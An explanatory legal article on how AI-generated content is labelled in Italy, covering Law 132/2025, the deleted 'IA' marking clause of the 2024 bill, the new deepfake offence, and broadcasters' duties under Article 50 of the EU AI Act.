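# AGCOM, Law 132/2025 and the labelling of AI-generated content in Italy

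## What Law 132/2025 says about labelling AI content

Law 132/2025, Italy's national law on artificial intelligence, dates from 23 September 2025 and took effect on 10 October 2025. It does not require anyone to label content made or altered with AI, and it does not amend the audiovisual code, which governs Italian television, radio, on-demand services and video-sharing platforms. The general duties to mark or disclose AI content in Italy come from Article 50 of the EU's AI Act.

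Law 132/2025, the Italian Parliament's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), has 28 articles. Most concern health care, employment, the professions, the courts, public administration and the national AI authorities. A few could be mistaken for labelling rules on a quick reading because they deal with news, transparency or deepfakes (AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic).

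### AGCOM, the audiovisual code and the AI Act

AGCOM, the Autorità per le garanzie nelle comunicazioni, is Italy's independent regulator for communications and media. Parliament created it in 1997. Its work covers telecommunications, broadcasting, publishing, postal services and, more recently, online platforms. Since 2023 it has also been Italy's Digital Services Coordinator, coordinating national supervision of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act.

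The audiovisual code, Legislative Decree 208/2021, implemented the EU's 2018 directive on audiovisual media in Italy. *The “television” to come* (Magnani, 2023) describes the code as covering radio, scheduled television, on-demand catalogues and video-sharing platforms, which organise but do not edit the videos their users upload. The government supplemented and corrected the code in March 2024 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Decreto legislativo 25 marzo 2024, n. 50*, 2024). The government's 2024 AI bill would have added labelling duties to the code, but the Senate deleted the clause.

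The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it applies directly in Italy without needing an Italian statute. Its rules grow stricter with the risk a system poses, and the government's explanatory report in the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026) lists four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. Most of the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. Providers develop an AI system, or have it developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. Deployers use a system under their own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when someone uses the system's output in the EU, so a studio outside the EU that makes synthetic video for an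 Italian channel can fall under it.

### How to check that the law has no labelling duty

An Italian statute that amends an earlier one has to name it and set out the new wording. Law 132/2025 does this for ten acts, and the audiovisual code (Legislative Decree 208/2021) is not among them.

| Act amended | Subject of the change | Article of Law 132/2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Decree-Law 179/2012 | AI in the health service | 10 |
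| Code of civil procedure | Which court hears cases about how an AI system works | 17 |
| Decree-Law 82/2021 | Tasks and governance of the cybersecurity agency | 18, 20(5), 28(1) |
| Decree-Law 22/2021 | Membership of the ministerial committee on digital transition | 19(5) |
| Legislative Decree 209/2023 | AI research as a qualification for a tax regime for workers moving to Italy | 22(1) |
| Law 633/1941 | Copyright | 25, 26(3) |
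| Criminal code | Deepfakes and other offences committed with AI | 26(1) |
| Civil code | Market rigging | 26(2) |
| Legislative Decree 58/1998 | Market manipulation | 26(4) |
| Law 90/2024 | Cybersecurity | 28(2) |

A text search gives the same result. The law does not contain "decreto legislativo 8 novembre 2021, n. 208", which is how Italian drafters cite the code, or the words "etichettatura" (labelling) or "filigrana" (watermark).

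These results apply to the consolidated text in force on 30 April 2026. It marks two passages as changed since enactment, but they concern the membership of a coordinating committee and the numbering of an aggravating circumstance in the criminal code, not labelling. Articles 3(5) and 4(1), the two that matter most for media, have the same wording in the original publication, the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025).

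The April date applies only to Law 132/2025. Other acts can amend the audiovisual code at any time, so the absence of a change in Law 132/2025 does not establish what the code says today. A broadcaster or its lawyer can check the code's consolidated text on Normattiva, the state's free database of legislation, by setting the version date to the relevant day.

### The provisions that come closest

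Under Article 3(5), Law 132/2025 creates no obligations beyond those in the AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks and underlie tools such as chatbots. The law therefore imposes no labelling duty stricter than Article 50 of the AI Act. Article 50 still applies in Italy, because the AI Act is binding there with or without a national statute. The limit in Article 3(5) covers only "la presente legge" (this law), so a later Italian act could add a labelling duty to the extent that EU law allowed it.

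Article 3 also sets out broader principles. AI systems and general-purpose models must respect transparency and "spiegabilità" (explainability), and their use must not harm the freedom of democratic debate through unlawful interference. These principles do not specify who would have to label what, or in which form, and Article 3(5) rules out using them to create an extra duty for AI systems.

The Ordine degli Avvocati di Sondrio's *In G.U. la nuova legge italiana sull’intelligenza artificiale*, a note by a provincial bar association, takes Article 3(5) to mean that the law adds no obligations to the European ones at all. For labelling that is right. For the law as a whole it looks too broad, because several articles do give people a right to know that someone is using AI:

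- Patients have a right to know about the use of AI in their care (Article 7(3)).
- Employers must inform workers about it, in the cases and in the manner that an existing decree on employment information lays down (Article 11(2)).
- Lawyers, architects and other members of the intellectual professions must tell clients, in clear and simple language, about the AI systems they use (Article 13(2)).
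- Public administrations must make the workings of their AI knowable to those concerned, and its use traceable (Article 14(1)).

All of these duties are owed to particular people, and none requires a label on the content. Under Article 13(2), an architect who uses AI to prepare a rendering has to tell the client, but the article does not require a notice on the rendering or disclosure to strangers who later see it online.

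Press coverage can be misleading on this point. On the day the law took effect, Sandonnini (2025) wrote in *Entra in vigore la legge 132/2025* that it introduces "obblighi di trasparenza" (transparency obligations) and protection against deepfakes. Both descriptions fit the text, since the law imposes the information duties just listed and Article 26 creates a new crime covering deepfakes, but neither means that AI-generated broadcasts or posts must carry a label.

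Under Article 4(1), the use of AI in news must not prejudice the freedom and pluralism of the media, freedom of expression, or the objectivity, completeness, impartiality and fairness of information. This is a general standard for how newsrooms use AI. The paragraph does not require labels, name an authority to check for them or set a penalty for omitting them. A bulletin that passed off a synthetic clip of a minister as real footage would be hard to reconcile with fairness ("lealtà"), and a clear caption would be the obvious way to avoid the problem. But an editor could also meet the standard by leaving the clip out, and could breach it by using a labelled clip in a one-sided report.

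AGCOM appears by name only once in the law, in Article 20(4). This is a saving clause, which preserves the existing powers of the data protection authority and of AGCOM as Digital Services Coordinator alongside those of the new AI authorities. It gives AGCOM no new powers, so it cannot serve as a basis for ordering a broadcaster to label AI content.

Chapter IV is still titled "Disposizioni a tutela degli utenti e in materia di diritto d'autore" (provisions to protect users and on copyright), but the only article left in it is Article 25, on copyright. The article that would have protected users was the labelling clause, which was deleted, and readers who rely on the table of contents may well look for it. Under Article 25, copyright protects works of human ingenuity, including those made with the help of AI tools, provided that they result from the author's own intellectual work. In a dispute,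 an author may need to show what that work was. Article 25 does not require anyone to label the finished piece as AI-assisted.

### The deepfake crime

Article 26 comes nearest to regulating AI content as such. It adds Article 612-quater to the criminal code, under the title "unlawful dissemination of content generated or altered with artificial intelligence systems". The penalty is imprisonment from one to five years. A conviction requires all of the following:

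1. The accused passed on, published or otherwise disseminated the material. Making a deepfake and keeping it is outside the article.
2. The material consists of images, videos or voices that someone has falsified or altered by means of AI. Written text is outside it too.
3. The material is capable of deceiving people about whether it is genuine.
4. The person harmed did not consent to the dissemination.
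5. The dissemination caused that person unjust harm ("danno ingiusto").

The offence applies to anyone, including broadcasters, companies and private individuals. The article does not provide for negligence, so under the general rule of the criminal code the prosecution has to prove intent.

Prosecutors normally need a formal complaint from the victim to proceed. They can act without one in three situations: when the offence is connected with another that they must prosecute on their own initiative, when the victim is incapable because of age or infirmity, and when the offence targets a public authority because of its functions. The third situation would include a fake video of a mayor made because of a decision the mayor took in office.

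The word "label" does not appear in these elements, and the crime is far from a breach of a labelling duty. If a channel airs an AI-generated street scene as background without disclosing it, viewers may be fooled, but there is no offence if nobody suffers unjust harm. If an actor agrees to let a producer publish a film with a clone of the actor's voice, the article does not apply, even if the film carries no notice. But if someone posts a fabricated recording of a shopkeeper insulting customers and the shop loses trade, that can be a crime, because the recording deceives people and causes damage.

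A label can still affect the outcome. If the fabricated recording opened with an unmistakable statement that it was synthetic, the defence could argue that it was not capable of deceiving anyone about its genuineness. The argument would be weaker if the label were a faint mark in one corner, or if it disappeared when people cropped and reposted the clip. The courts will have to decide what kind of label is enough to defeat this element, and the article does not exempt labelled material. A labelled deepfake may also break other rules, such as those on defamation.

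A labelling duty applies before any harm occurs, to harmless and harmful material alike, and a regulator can enforce it without waiting for a victim to come forward. Article 612-quater instead creates a crime, which is prosecuted in court after the harm has occurred, and gives AGCOM no role. Compliance staff who treat Article 612-quater as their labelling rule will therefore miss most of the content that Article 50 of the AI Act covers.

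The rest of Article 26 also punishes what people do with AI. Article 294 of the criminal code, which protects citizens' political rights against violence, threats and deception, now sets a prison term of two to six years when the deception involves AI. This could cover a synthetic recording designed to keep people from voting. Market rigging and market manipulation carry two to seven years when the offender uses AI. A new general aggravating circumstance applies to other crimes when AI served as an insidious means, hindered public or private defence, or made the consequences worse.

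In Article 24(5)(a), Parliament also instructs the government to provide tools, including interim measures, for stopping the spread of unlawfully generated content and removing it, backed by effective penalties. These tools would apply to material that is already unlawful and would not require labels on lawful synthetic content. On 10 June 2026, the Consiglio dei Ministri (2026) gave preliminary approval to two draft decrees under the law. Its detailed announcement mentions no labelling duty in either.

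## The labelling clause in the 2024 bill and why it was deleted

According to the Camera dei deputati, Italy's lower house, the government presented its AI bill to the Senate on 20 May 2024. The labelling clause, which never became law, was Article 23 of that bill. Its wording appears in the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the version that two Senate committees sent to the full chamber in March 2025. That document prints the government's clause in the left-hand column and one word, "Soppresso" (deleted), in the right-hand column.

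The clause would have changed the audiovisual code in four places. The smallest change would have added a mention of AI to the existing ban on manipulating news in ways that viewers cannot recognise. Because the ban already covers techniques of every kind, this would have made it more explicit but no wider. The Italian Parliament's research dossier of June 2024 nevertheless describes the change as an extension of the ban, and its side-by-side table omits the added words. The bill's own text is therefore a more reliable source for reconstructing the clause.

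### The "IA" mark on broadcast content

The main change was a new Article 40-bis, which would have applied to any informational content ("contenuto informativo") that audiovisual and radio providers distributed on any platform, including video on demand and streaming. The content would have needed a mark if AI had generated it completely, or altered it even in part, in a way that presented data, facts and information as real when they were not. For example, a clip that used AI to make a minister appear to say something they never said would have needed a mark, but footage that an editor had only sharpened with an AI tool would not, as long as it still showed what had happened.

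The labelling duty would have fallen on the author or, if different, the holder of the rights to exploit the content commercially. A channel usually holds those rights for bulletins it produces, but the duty for a clip bought from an agency could have rested with the agency, even though only the channel controls what viewers see when the programme returns from an advertising break. The bill did not settle who would be responsible for a missing mark in that case.

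The bill would have required an identifying sign with the acronym "IA", for "intelligenza artificiale". A watermark would have counted only if users could clearly see and recognise it, so a signal that only software can read would not have qualified. Audio could have been labelled with either announcements or "technologies suited to allowing recognition". The second option is vague, and a producer might have argued that it covered a marker listeners cannot hear.

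Article 40-bis also required the mark to appear at the start and end of both the broadcast and the content, and each time the programme resumed after advertising. A half-hour news programme with two advertising breaks and one AI-altered clip would have needed six marks.

| Time | Event | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 20:00 | Programme starts | 1 |
| 20:10 | Programme resumes after the first break | 2 |
| 20:14 | Altered clip starts | 3 |
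| 20:15 | Altered clip ends | 4 |
| 20:22 | Programme resumes after the second break | 5 |
| 20:30 | Programme ends | 6 |

One altered clip would have required four marks, plus one for each break. A second would have added two more, for its own start and end.

Despite this repetition, the scheme protected viewers unevenly. In the example, viewers would have seen "IA" at 20:10, four minutes before the AI-generated clip, and again at 20:22, perhaps during a report with nothing artificial in it. But the mark did not have to stay on screen while the clip ran. A viewer who switched on halfway through the clip would have missed it, and anyone could have cut out the middle of the clip and reposted it without the mark.

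The clause did not require a mark on content that was part of a manifestly creative, satirical, artistic or fictional work or programme, subject to the rights and freedoms of third parties. A comedy sketch using a cloned voice of the prime minister would normally have been exempt. A dramatised reconstruction in an investigative programme would have been harder to classify, because viewers expect such a programme to be factual.

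### Platforms, codes and fines

The bill would have added two provisions on video-sharing platforms under Italian jurisdiction to Article 42 of the code. One would have required platforms to take appropriate measures to protect the general public from informational content that AI had generated or altered to present false things as real. Article 42 already required such measures against videos that could harm minors, that incite violence or hatred, or whose distribution is a crime, such as terrorist provocation and child sexual abuse material. The bill would have added misleading AI informational content to that list even where it was lawful. It exempted satire and fiction from the mark under Article 40-bis, but not from the platform provision.

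The other addition would have made platforms offer a tool for uploaders to declare AI content in their videos. The drafters modelled it on a tool that the code already required for declaring advertising. It applied well beyond news, to any content that AI had generated or altered, even partly or harmlessly, if the uploader knew this or could reasonably be presumed to know. But the bill only obliged platforms to provide the tool. It did not require uploaders to use it or platforms to show viewers their declarations.

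AGCOM was to promote codes of conduct with broadcasters and platforms, which could be self-regulatory or co-regulatory. Under co-regulation, the industry drafts the rules or helps to draft them, and a public regulator backs them. The bill already set out the main duties, so the codes would mostly have supplied practical detail, such as the size of the mark. On 30 July 2024 the Senate's budget committee noted the government's assurance that promoting the codes was ordinary work for AGCOM and would cost nothing extra. The government said the same about establishing breaches and imposing fines, and pointed out that a 2023 decree had added 23 posts to AGCOM's staff.

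Under Article 67 of the code, AGCOM could have imposed a fine of between €10,329 and €258,228 for a breach of Article 40-bis, taking account of its gravity, consequences and duration, and whether it was repeated. The Italian Parliament's table shows that the same range applied in 2024 to breaches of the advertising rules. For breaches of the rules supporting European and independent productions, fines ranged from €100,000 to €5 million, or up to 1% of annual turnover if that was more.

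The new penalty did not cover the additions to Article 42, so enforcement against platforms would have depended on sanctions already in the code. The bill also did not specify whether leaving all six marks out of a programme counted as one breach or six.

### Gaps in the drafting

The clause's heading referred to identifying "textual, photographic, audiovisual and radio" content, but the duty to mark applied only to what audiovisual and radio providers distributed. A synthetic photograph could therefore have needed a mark in a television bulletin but not on a newspaper's front page. A separate bill, the Senato della Repubblica's *DDL S. 917*, applies more broadly, to all editorial content that AI creates in whole or in part, including texts, videos, images and voices. It leaves the manner of labelling to an AGCOM regulation, due within 60 days of the law's entry into force.

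The government's bill also did not define "informational content". Its article on definitions covered only AI systems, data and AI models. A news bulletin would clearly have qualified, but there might have been disputes over talk shows or celebrity documentaries.

The wording on consent was also a problem. Article 40-bis described content that AI had generated or altered "after obtaining the consent of the rights holders". Read literally, this exempted a fake made from stolen footage from the labelling duty, which is very unlikely to have been the aim. The phrase may have been meant as a separate reminder to clear the rights, but it was not worded that way.

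The grammar also left it unclear whether the words about presenting false things as real applied to both fully AI-generated and altered content, or only to altered content. A synthetic voice giving an accurate weather forecast would have needed an announcement only under the second reading.

### From notification to deletion

Italy notified the bill to the European Commission on 2 August 2024 (Agrati, 2025, *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche*). Directive 2015/1535 requires member states to send the Commission their draft technical rules, including rules on online services, and to wait three months before adopting them. If the Commission thinks a draft conflicts with EU law, it can issue a formal objection, called a detailed opinion, which extends the wait. It issued one on 4 November 2024. *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”* (Burelli, 2025) estimates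 that Italy had to wait until about December. The waiting period therefore ended well before the Senate voted, but the objection still stood, and Italy risked infringement proceedings if it ignored it.

The Senate's committee on EU policies summarised the opinion, C(2024) 7814, on 27 November. According to its summary, the Commission sent the opinion on 5 November. The Commission considered that the visible "IA" sign or audio announcement in Article 40-bis overlapped with Article 50(2) and (4) of the AI Act and went beyond them. It was more tentative about the platforms' duty to protect the public, finding it unclear how the provision avoided overlapping with Article 50(1), (2) and (4). The committee mentioned no objection to the added words on manipulated news.

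Sources differ on how much of the bill the Commission formally opposed. Burelli and Agrati both rely on a Chamber record of 11 November 2024 and name only two targets, the labelling clause and a preference for data centres in Italy when public bodies buy AI. The committee's summary includes the labelling clause too, but it also lists remarks on definitions, health care, the professions, the courts and the independence of the AI authorities. The directive allows the Commission to make comments as well as formal objections, which may account for the difference.

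In July 2024 the Senate's constitutional affairs committee stated that the bill did not overlap with the AI Act. On 20 November, two weeks after the Commission's opinion, the EU policies committee still found no problem under EU law. A week later it approved the amendments on condition that the opinion be respected. It cited two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, *Variola* and *Amsterdam Bulb*, for the rule that states may not copy an EU regulation into national law and so hide its EU origin.

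The two committees in charge of the bill completed their text on 19 March 2025. They removed the whole article, including the harmless words on manipulated news, instead of rewriting the contested duties. They also added the paragraph that became Article 3(5), which bars the law from going beyond the AI Act.

The Senate approved the bill without the clause on 20 March 2025. The Chamber made other changes but did not restore the clause, and approved the bill on 25 June. The Senate gave final approval on 17 September (Senato della Repubblica, *Resoconto stenografico*, 2025).

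Agrati considers the deletion the most significant change the Senate made, but it is easy to overlook because later texts use the clause's number, Article 23, for other subjects. In the Italian Parliament's dossier of March 2025, Article 23 is the article on copyright, and in Law 132/2025 as enacted, it concerns investment in AI, cybersecurity and quantum computing. A contract or compliance manual that cites "Article 23" as the source of an Italian labelling duty is citing the deleted clause of the 2024 bill.

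### Could Italy have gone further than the AI Act?

Parliament deleted the clause because the Commission objected to it. No court ruled on the clause, so it is unclear how much of the objection a court would have upheld.

One argument against the clause is that it duplicated EU law. A national statute that restates a directly applicable regulation can lead people to mistake the duty for a purely Italian one, even though the Court of Justice has the final say on what EU law means. Agrati explains that a state may adopt measures to implement a regulation, provided they do not obstruct its direct application, do not disguise its EU origin, and stay within the discretion the regulation leaves. On this argument, a national rule can be unlawful even if it adds nothing to the regulation. Burelli applies the argument to the platform provisions, which she thinks pursued the same aims as Article 50.

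The other part is about "gold-plating", which means adding national burdens to an EU requirement. Article 50 requires disclosure in certain cases but does not require the letters "IA" or a new mark after every advertising break. Burelli and Agrati both regard the Italian version as stricter, and they are clearly right about the form of the label.

The bill's marking duty covered only informational content from audiovisual and radio providers, and it exempted satire and fiction. For those works it was looser than the AI Act, which keeps a lighter form of disclosure. Burelli makes the clause look stricter than it was, because she summarises it as covering any content that AI creates or alters and refers to platforms transmitting content of any type. Her comparison of the clause with Article 50 of the Act is much stronger than her comparison with Article 53(1)(c), which makes developers of general-purpose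 models adopt a copyright policy and has little to do with labelling.

The gold-plating argument is strongest if the AI Act harmonises the field completely, leaving states no room to add anything, but Burelli herself doubts that it does. She accepts that the choice of a regulation suggests complete harmonisation, but notes that the Act is not especially prescriptive and leaves states several areas in which to act. Its harmonisation therefore seems to her neither minimal nor, strictly speaking, maximal. She does not think this justifies the clause, because the objection to duplication would remain.

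Article 50(6) of the Act gives Italy a better argument than either author considers. Under that provision, the transparency duties in Article 50 do not affect other transparency obligations that EU or national law places on deployers. A journalist or production company that uses an AI tool professionally to alter a clip is a deployer, so a national duty on them is not excluded merely because it goes further than Article 50. The argument does not cover everyone Article 40-bis would have bound. A company that only bought the rights to a finished clip has not used an AI system, and Article 50(6) does not mention national duties on providers of AI systems.

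The EU's audiovisual media services directive also gives Italy limited support. Article 4(1) lets states impose more detailed or stricter rules on media service providers under their jurisdiction, in the fields that the directive coordinates, and Article 28b(6) contains a similar permission for video-sharing platforms. Both require the national rules to comply with the rest of EU law, including the AI Act. The directive does not cover radio, and its permission concerns media companies, whereas Article 40-bis placed the duty on authors and rights holders.

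The Commission's complaint about overlap was therefore justified, at least for Article 40-bis, which set up a self-contained Italian regime with no reference to Article 50. Its complaint that Italy had gone beyond the Act was weaker where the duty fell on deployers. A shorter clause requiring broadcasters that use AI to add a visible mark, beyond what Article 50 requires, would have had a reasonable chance of surviving.

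## What must be labelled now under EU law

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to put a machine-readable mark in their systems' output. Deployers have to tell the audience about deepfakes and certain AI-written texts. An Italian broadcaster, radio station, streaming service or publisher can be a provider, a deployer, both or neither, so it should work out its role first.

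The most detailed guide to the article is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects the guidelines to be the main reference for the national authorities that enforce the article. The Commission's page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) has an Italian version to download.

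### Provider, deployer or neither

A media company that uses an AI tool bought from a supplier is normally a deployer, even without technical control over the tool, as long as it decides what to use the tool for and how. Its journalists and designers are not separate deployers when they work under its instructions. The company also remains the deployer if a freelancer operates the tool on its behalf and under its control.

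A company that builds and uses its own system is also a provider, even if only its staff use it. A radio station that builds a voice-cloning tool and broadcasts the cloned voice must therefore mark the output and tell listeners. A publisher that retrains another company's system on its own archive and puts the result into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new system.

According to the guidelines, a broadcaster that only transmits AI content made by others is neither a provider nor a deployer. The same goes for a company that commissions an advertisement without controlling whether and how the agency uses AI. The European Commission strongly encourages such broadcasters to preserve existing marks and labels, but the AI Act does not oblige them to. Other laws or professional rules may still require a broadcaster to label the material.

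Under the guidelines, deployers in long production chains should take proportionate steps to ensure their labels reach the audience, for example through conditions in their agreements with distributors. A channel buying a documentary can also use its contract to protect itself, by asking the producer to declare any deepfakes and deliver the film with the labels already in it.

### The machine-readable mark

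Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a way that software can read. People must also have a way to check whether the content came from AI. Providers can use watermarks, metadata (information attached to the file) or other techniques, alone or in combination.

The Act requires these solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Interoperable means that detection works across different companies' systems, and robust means that it still works after common alterations and deliberate attacks.

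The duty does not cover AI that only assists with standard editing or leaves the substance of the input unchanged. This exemption does not apply to summarising an article, inserting a person into a photograph so that its meaning changes, or producing realistic speech in a particular person's voice. In film and animation, only the final output needs a mark.

Most newsrooms will not have to build any of this, because the tool's supplier is the provider. But they cannot use the supplier's mark in place of their own label, because the guidelines require deployers' labels to be perceptible without special tools, and viewers cannot see metadata.

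### Deepfakes

Under Article 50(4), a deployer that uses AI to make or alter a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, whether or not it intends to deceive. The deployer must consider everyone it can reasonably expect to see or hear the material, including children and older people, who may be easier to mislead.

A deepfake must resemble something "existing", which DLA Piper (2026) calls the key word of the definition. Under the guidelines, a subject counts as existing if it could plausibly exist, so a realistic synthetic newsreader can be a deepfake even if it isn't modelled on a real person. A broadcaster could argue that the Act's wording is narrower, but adding a label costs far less than testing that argument in court.

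Several of the Commission's examples come from the media:

- A podcast in which AI clones the voices of a newspaper's regular presenters to discuss the news is a deepfake.
- A radio broadcast with reduced noise and evened-out volume is not, provided that the words and the way of speaking stay the same.
- A science programme is not a deepfake merely because its real presenter walks in front of an AI-altered animation of retreating glaciers.
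- Removing a passer-by from the background of a picture may be too minor to count, but substantial AI editing of the background in a news photograph may mislead people.

Approval by an editor does not remove the duty, because the exception for human review applies only to text.

A lighter rule applies when the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar work or programme. The deployer must still disclose it, but in a way that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. Examples are a film with a digitally de-aged actor and an image that plainly mocks a politician's decisions. If a work is both creative and informative, its informative side takes priority under the guidelines, so an investigative programme's reconstruction that uses a real minister's cloned voice would normally need the ordinary label.

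*The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) points out that there is no detailed guidance on what the lighter disclosure should look like. A notice before a film seems sensible in a cinema, where people usually watch from the start, but less so on a television channel.

### AI-written text

AI-generated or AI-altered text needs a label if someone publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Under the guidelines, such matters include politics, justice, health, the environment and consumer safety, as well as economic, scientific and cultural developments that may be publicly debated. An AI summary of a reporter's article on a town council decision needs a label when the newspaper posts it on its website. A fantasy novel does not, nor does a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it.

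No label is needed if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must examine the substance and check the facts. A grammar check, a cursory approval or a review by another AI system does not count. Under the guidelines, the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility should also be easy to find.

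The exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the editor approves the text. A newspaper that uses AI to shorten approved articles for its app must therefore review the short versions or label them. Otherwise, an ordinary newspaper with working editors will rarely have to label text. According to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026), media services that sign the EU's code of practice can rely on their existing editorial procedures.

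The guidelines describe text as characters that people can read. An AI-written bulletin that a human presenter reads on the radio therefore seems not to need a label, but the same script on the station's website needs one unless an editor has reviewed it.

### When and how the notice must appear

Article 50(5) requires a clear and distinguishable notice, at the latest when a person is first exposed to the content. The notice must also meet any applicable accessibility rules. The article does not prescribe letters, a symbol or a position on screen. A notice in the terms of use or behind several menus is not clear and distinguishable, because people can easily miss it.

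Each viewer's first exposure counts separately. If a deployer can foresee that some people will join late, a notice at the start is not enough, and the guidelines call for further notices where possible. This matters more to broadcasters than to cinemas because people often join live television and radio partway through.

The code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, gives more practical detail. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that the code is voluntary and adds no obligations to the Act. Under the guidelines, supervisors will focus on whether signatories follow a code that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed as adequate. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply, and the guidelines suggest that they compare their measures with the code's. A broadcaster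 that uses AI tools but doesn't provide them can sign only the section for deployers.

The code comes with three free, optional icons. Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reproduces the Commission's instructions for them. One icon is for content generated entirely by AI, and another is for human-made content that AI partly modified. The third, a basic icon, can accompany more specific text such as "voices generated with". Using an icon does not in itself prove compliance.

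Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* summarises the placement rules by medium:

- **Video:** the label goes in an unobstructed position, with the top-right corner as the suggested place. It appears at the start and again after any advertising break.
- **Audio:** a spoken notice in plain language comes at the start, with repeated reminders in live or long recordings. If the device has a screen, an icon should appear there too.
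- **Text:** the label goes above or near the headline.

Dignited wrongly treats satire as exempt from the disclosure duty, so a company should check these details against the code before building them into its systems.

The Commission's instructions set no minimum display time for a label, but one that appears for a limited time should stay long enough for people with cognitive or processing difficulties to read and understand it. The label should also normally be part of the picture, so that it remains visible when people download or reshare the content. During a live programme, it is safest to keep the icon on screen for as long as the deepfake lasts.

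Dignited reports that a signatory's own labels must keep the capitals "AI" as their main visual element. This may be awkward in Italy, where the abbreviation is "IA". Article 50 requires neither abbreviation, so a company that has not signed the code can use "IA" if its audience will understand it.

### Dates and fines

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, known as the AI Omnibus, extended the deadline for complying with Article 50(2) to 2 December 2026 for providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026. That deadline has now passed.

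The amendment, which Certifico reproduces in Italian, mentions only providers and Article 50(2), though the Commission's page on the code describes the exception loosely and might suggest that it also covers deployers. DLA Piper likewise states that deployers' duties applied from 2 August without deferral. A broadcaster that aired an unlabelled deepfake made in September therefore cannot rely on the longer deadline. Signatories to the code have one later deadline, 2 February 2027, for a commitment on interoperable watermark detection.

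According to the guidelines, a deepfake made before 2 August 2026 needs no label under Article 50, although the Commission encourages companies to add one. For text, the date of publication also matters, so an AI-written article from July that a newspaper first published in September needed a label unless the exception for editorial review applied.

The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A local radio company with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000, while the deleted clause would have exposed it to a fine of up to €258,228. For a large broadcaster, the maximum under the AI Act is at least 58 times the maximum under the deleted clause.

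### The altered news clip

Suppose the AI-altered clip shown from 20:14 to 20:15 in the earlier half-hour bulletin makes a minister appear to say something the minister never said. If the channel's own staff altered the clip after 2 August 2026, the channel is the deployer and must disclose the deepfake. News is informative, so the lighter rule for creative works does not apply.

A visible label must appear when the clip starts at 20:14. Keeping it on screen until 20:15 also informs viewers who tune in partway through. Article 50 requires no label when the programme starts at 20:00 or after the advertising breaks at 20:10 and 20:22, because the clip is not on screen then. One continuous label can replace the six marks that the deleted clause would have required, and it protects viewers better. A radio version with the minister's cloned voice would need an audible notice.

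If a news agency made the clip and the channel only broadcast it, the agency is the deployer. The channel should keep the agency's label, but if the agency never added one, the channel has not breached Article 50. It may still have breached the rules on fair and accurate news. In either case, the provider of the AI tool must ensure that the clip carries a machine-readable mark.

| | Article 50 (in force) | Deleted clause (never law) |
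|---|---|---|
| Who labels | Providers mark output; deployers disclose deepfakes and some texts | Author or holder of the commercial rights |
| Trigger | For providers, synthetic content; for deployers, deepfakes and unreviewed public-interest text | Informational content on audiovisual or radio services that AI made or altered to present false things as real |
| Form | Machine-readable mark from providers; perceptible notice from deployers, with no set wording | "IA" sign or visible watermark; for audio, an announcement or suitable technology |
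| Placement | No later than each person's first exposure | Start and end of programme and content, and after each advertising break |
| Satire | Lighter disclosure | No mark |
| Uploads by users | Private users have no duty; professional users must label | Platforms had to offer a declaration tool, but users did not have to use it |

### Private uploads and very large platforms

People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no labelling duty under Article 50. The guidelines expressly apply this exemption to private individuals who make deepfakes and post them on social media. Anyone who regularly earns money from the activity is acting professionally, so an influencer with paying sponsors is not exempt.

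In June, Garina thought the draft guidelines might still require individuals to label publicly shared deepfakes on matters of public interest. The final version does not make that exception. A resident who posts a fake video of the local mayor for personal reasons need not label it, even during an election campaign. If a national television channel then shows the video unaltered, the channel is not a deployer either, so nobody has a duty under Article 50 to label the deepfake visibly. The deleted clause placed the duty on the author or rights holder, so it could have covered the broadcast if the video presented false information as real.

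The company behind the AI tool must still mark the output, and the resident may be committing a crime if the video deceives people and causes unjust harm.

The EU's Digital Services Act can also lead to a visible label. It requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the systemic risks their services create. Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent markings on deceptive images, audio and video among the measures they can choose, along with an easy way for users to flag such material. They do not have to label every deepfake, and the provision does not apply to smaller platforms.

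Article 35(1)(k) is nevertheless broader than Article 50 in that it covers deceptive content made with any tool, including ordinary editing software, whether the uploader is a private person or a company. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the code encourages platforms to offer the EU icon, or an equivalent, when people upload content. A broadcaster can use a platform's labelling tool to fulfil its own duty there if the resulting label is clear, but it still needs to label the same video on its own website.

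### Lost and overlooked labels

Critics doubt that marks will survive. Garina reports that no single technique currently meets all four of the Act's technical requirements. Forensic detection, which looks for signs of AI in the content itself, is not yet reliable enough to make up for this. There are also no common benchmarks, so providers will at first judge their solutions largely by their own tests. Slaughter and May adds that it may be hard to decide who is liable if someone removes the mark from a deepfake and then spreads the deepfake widely.

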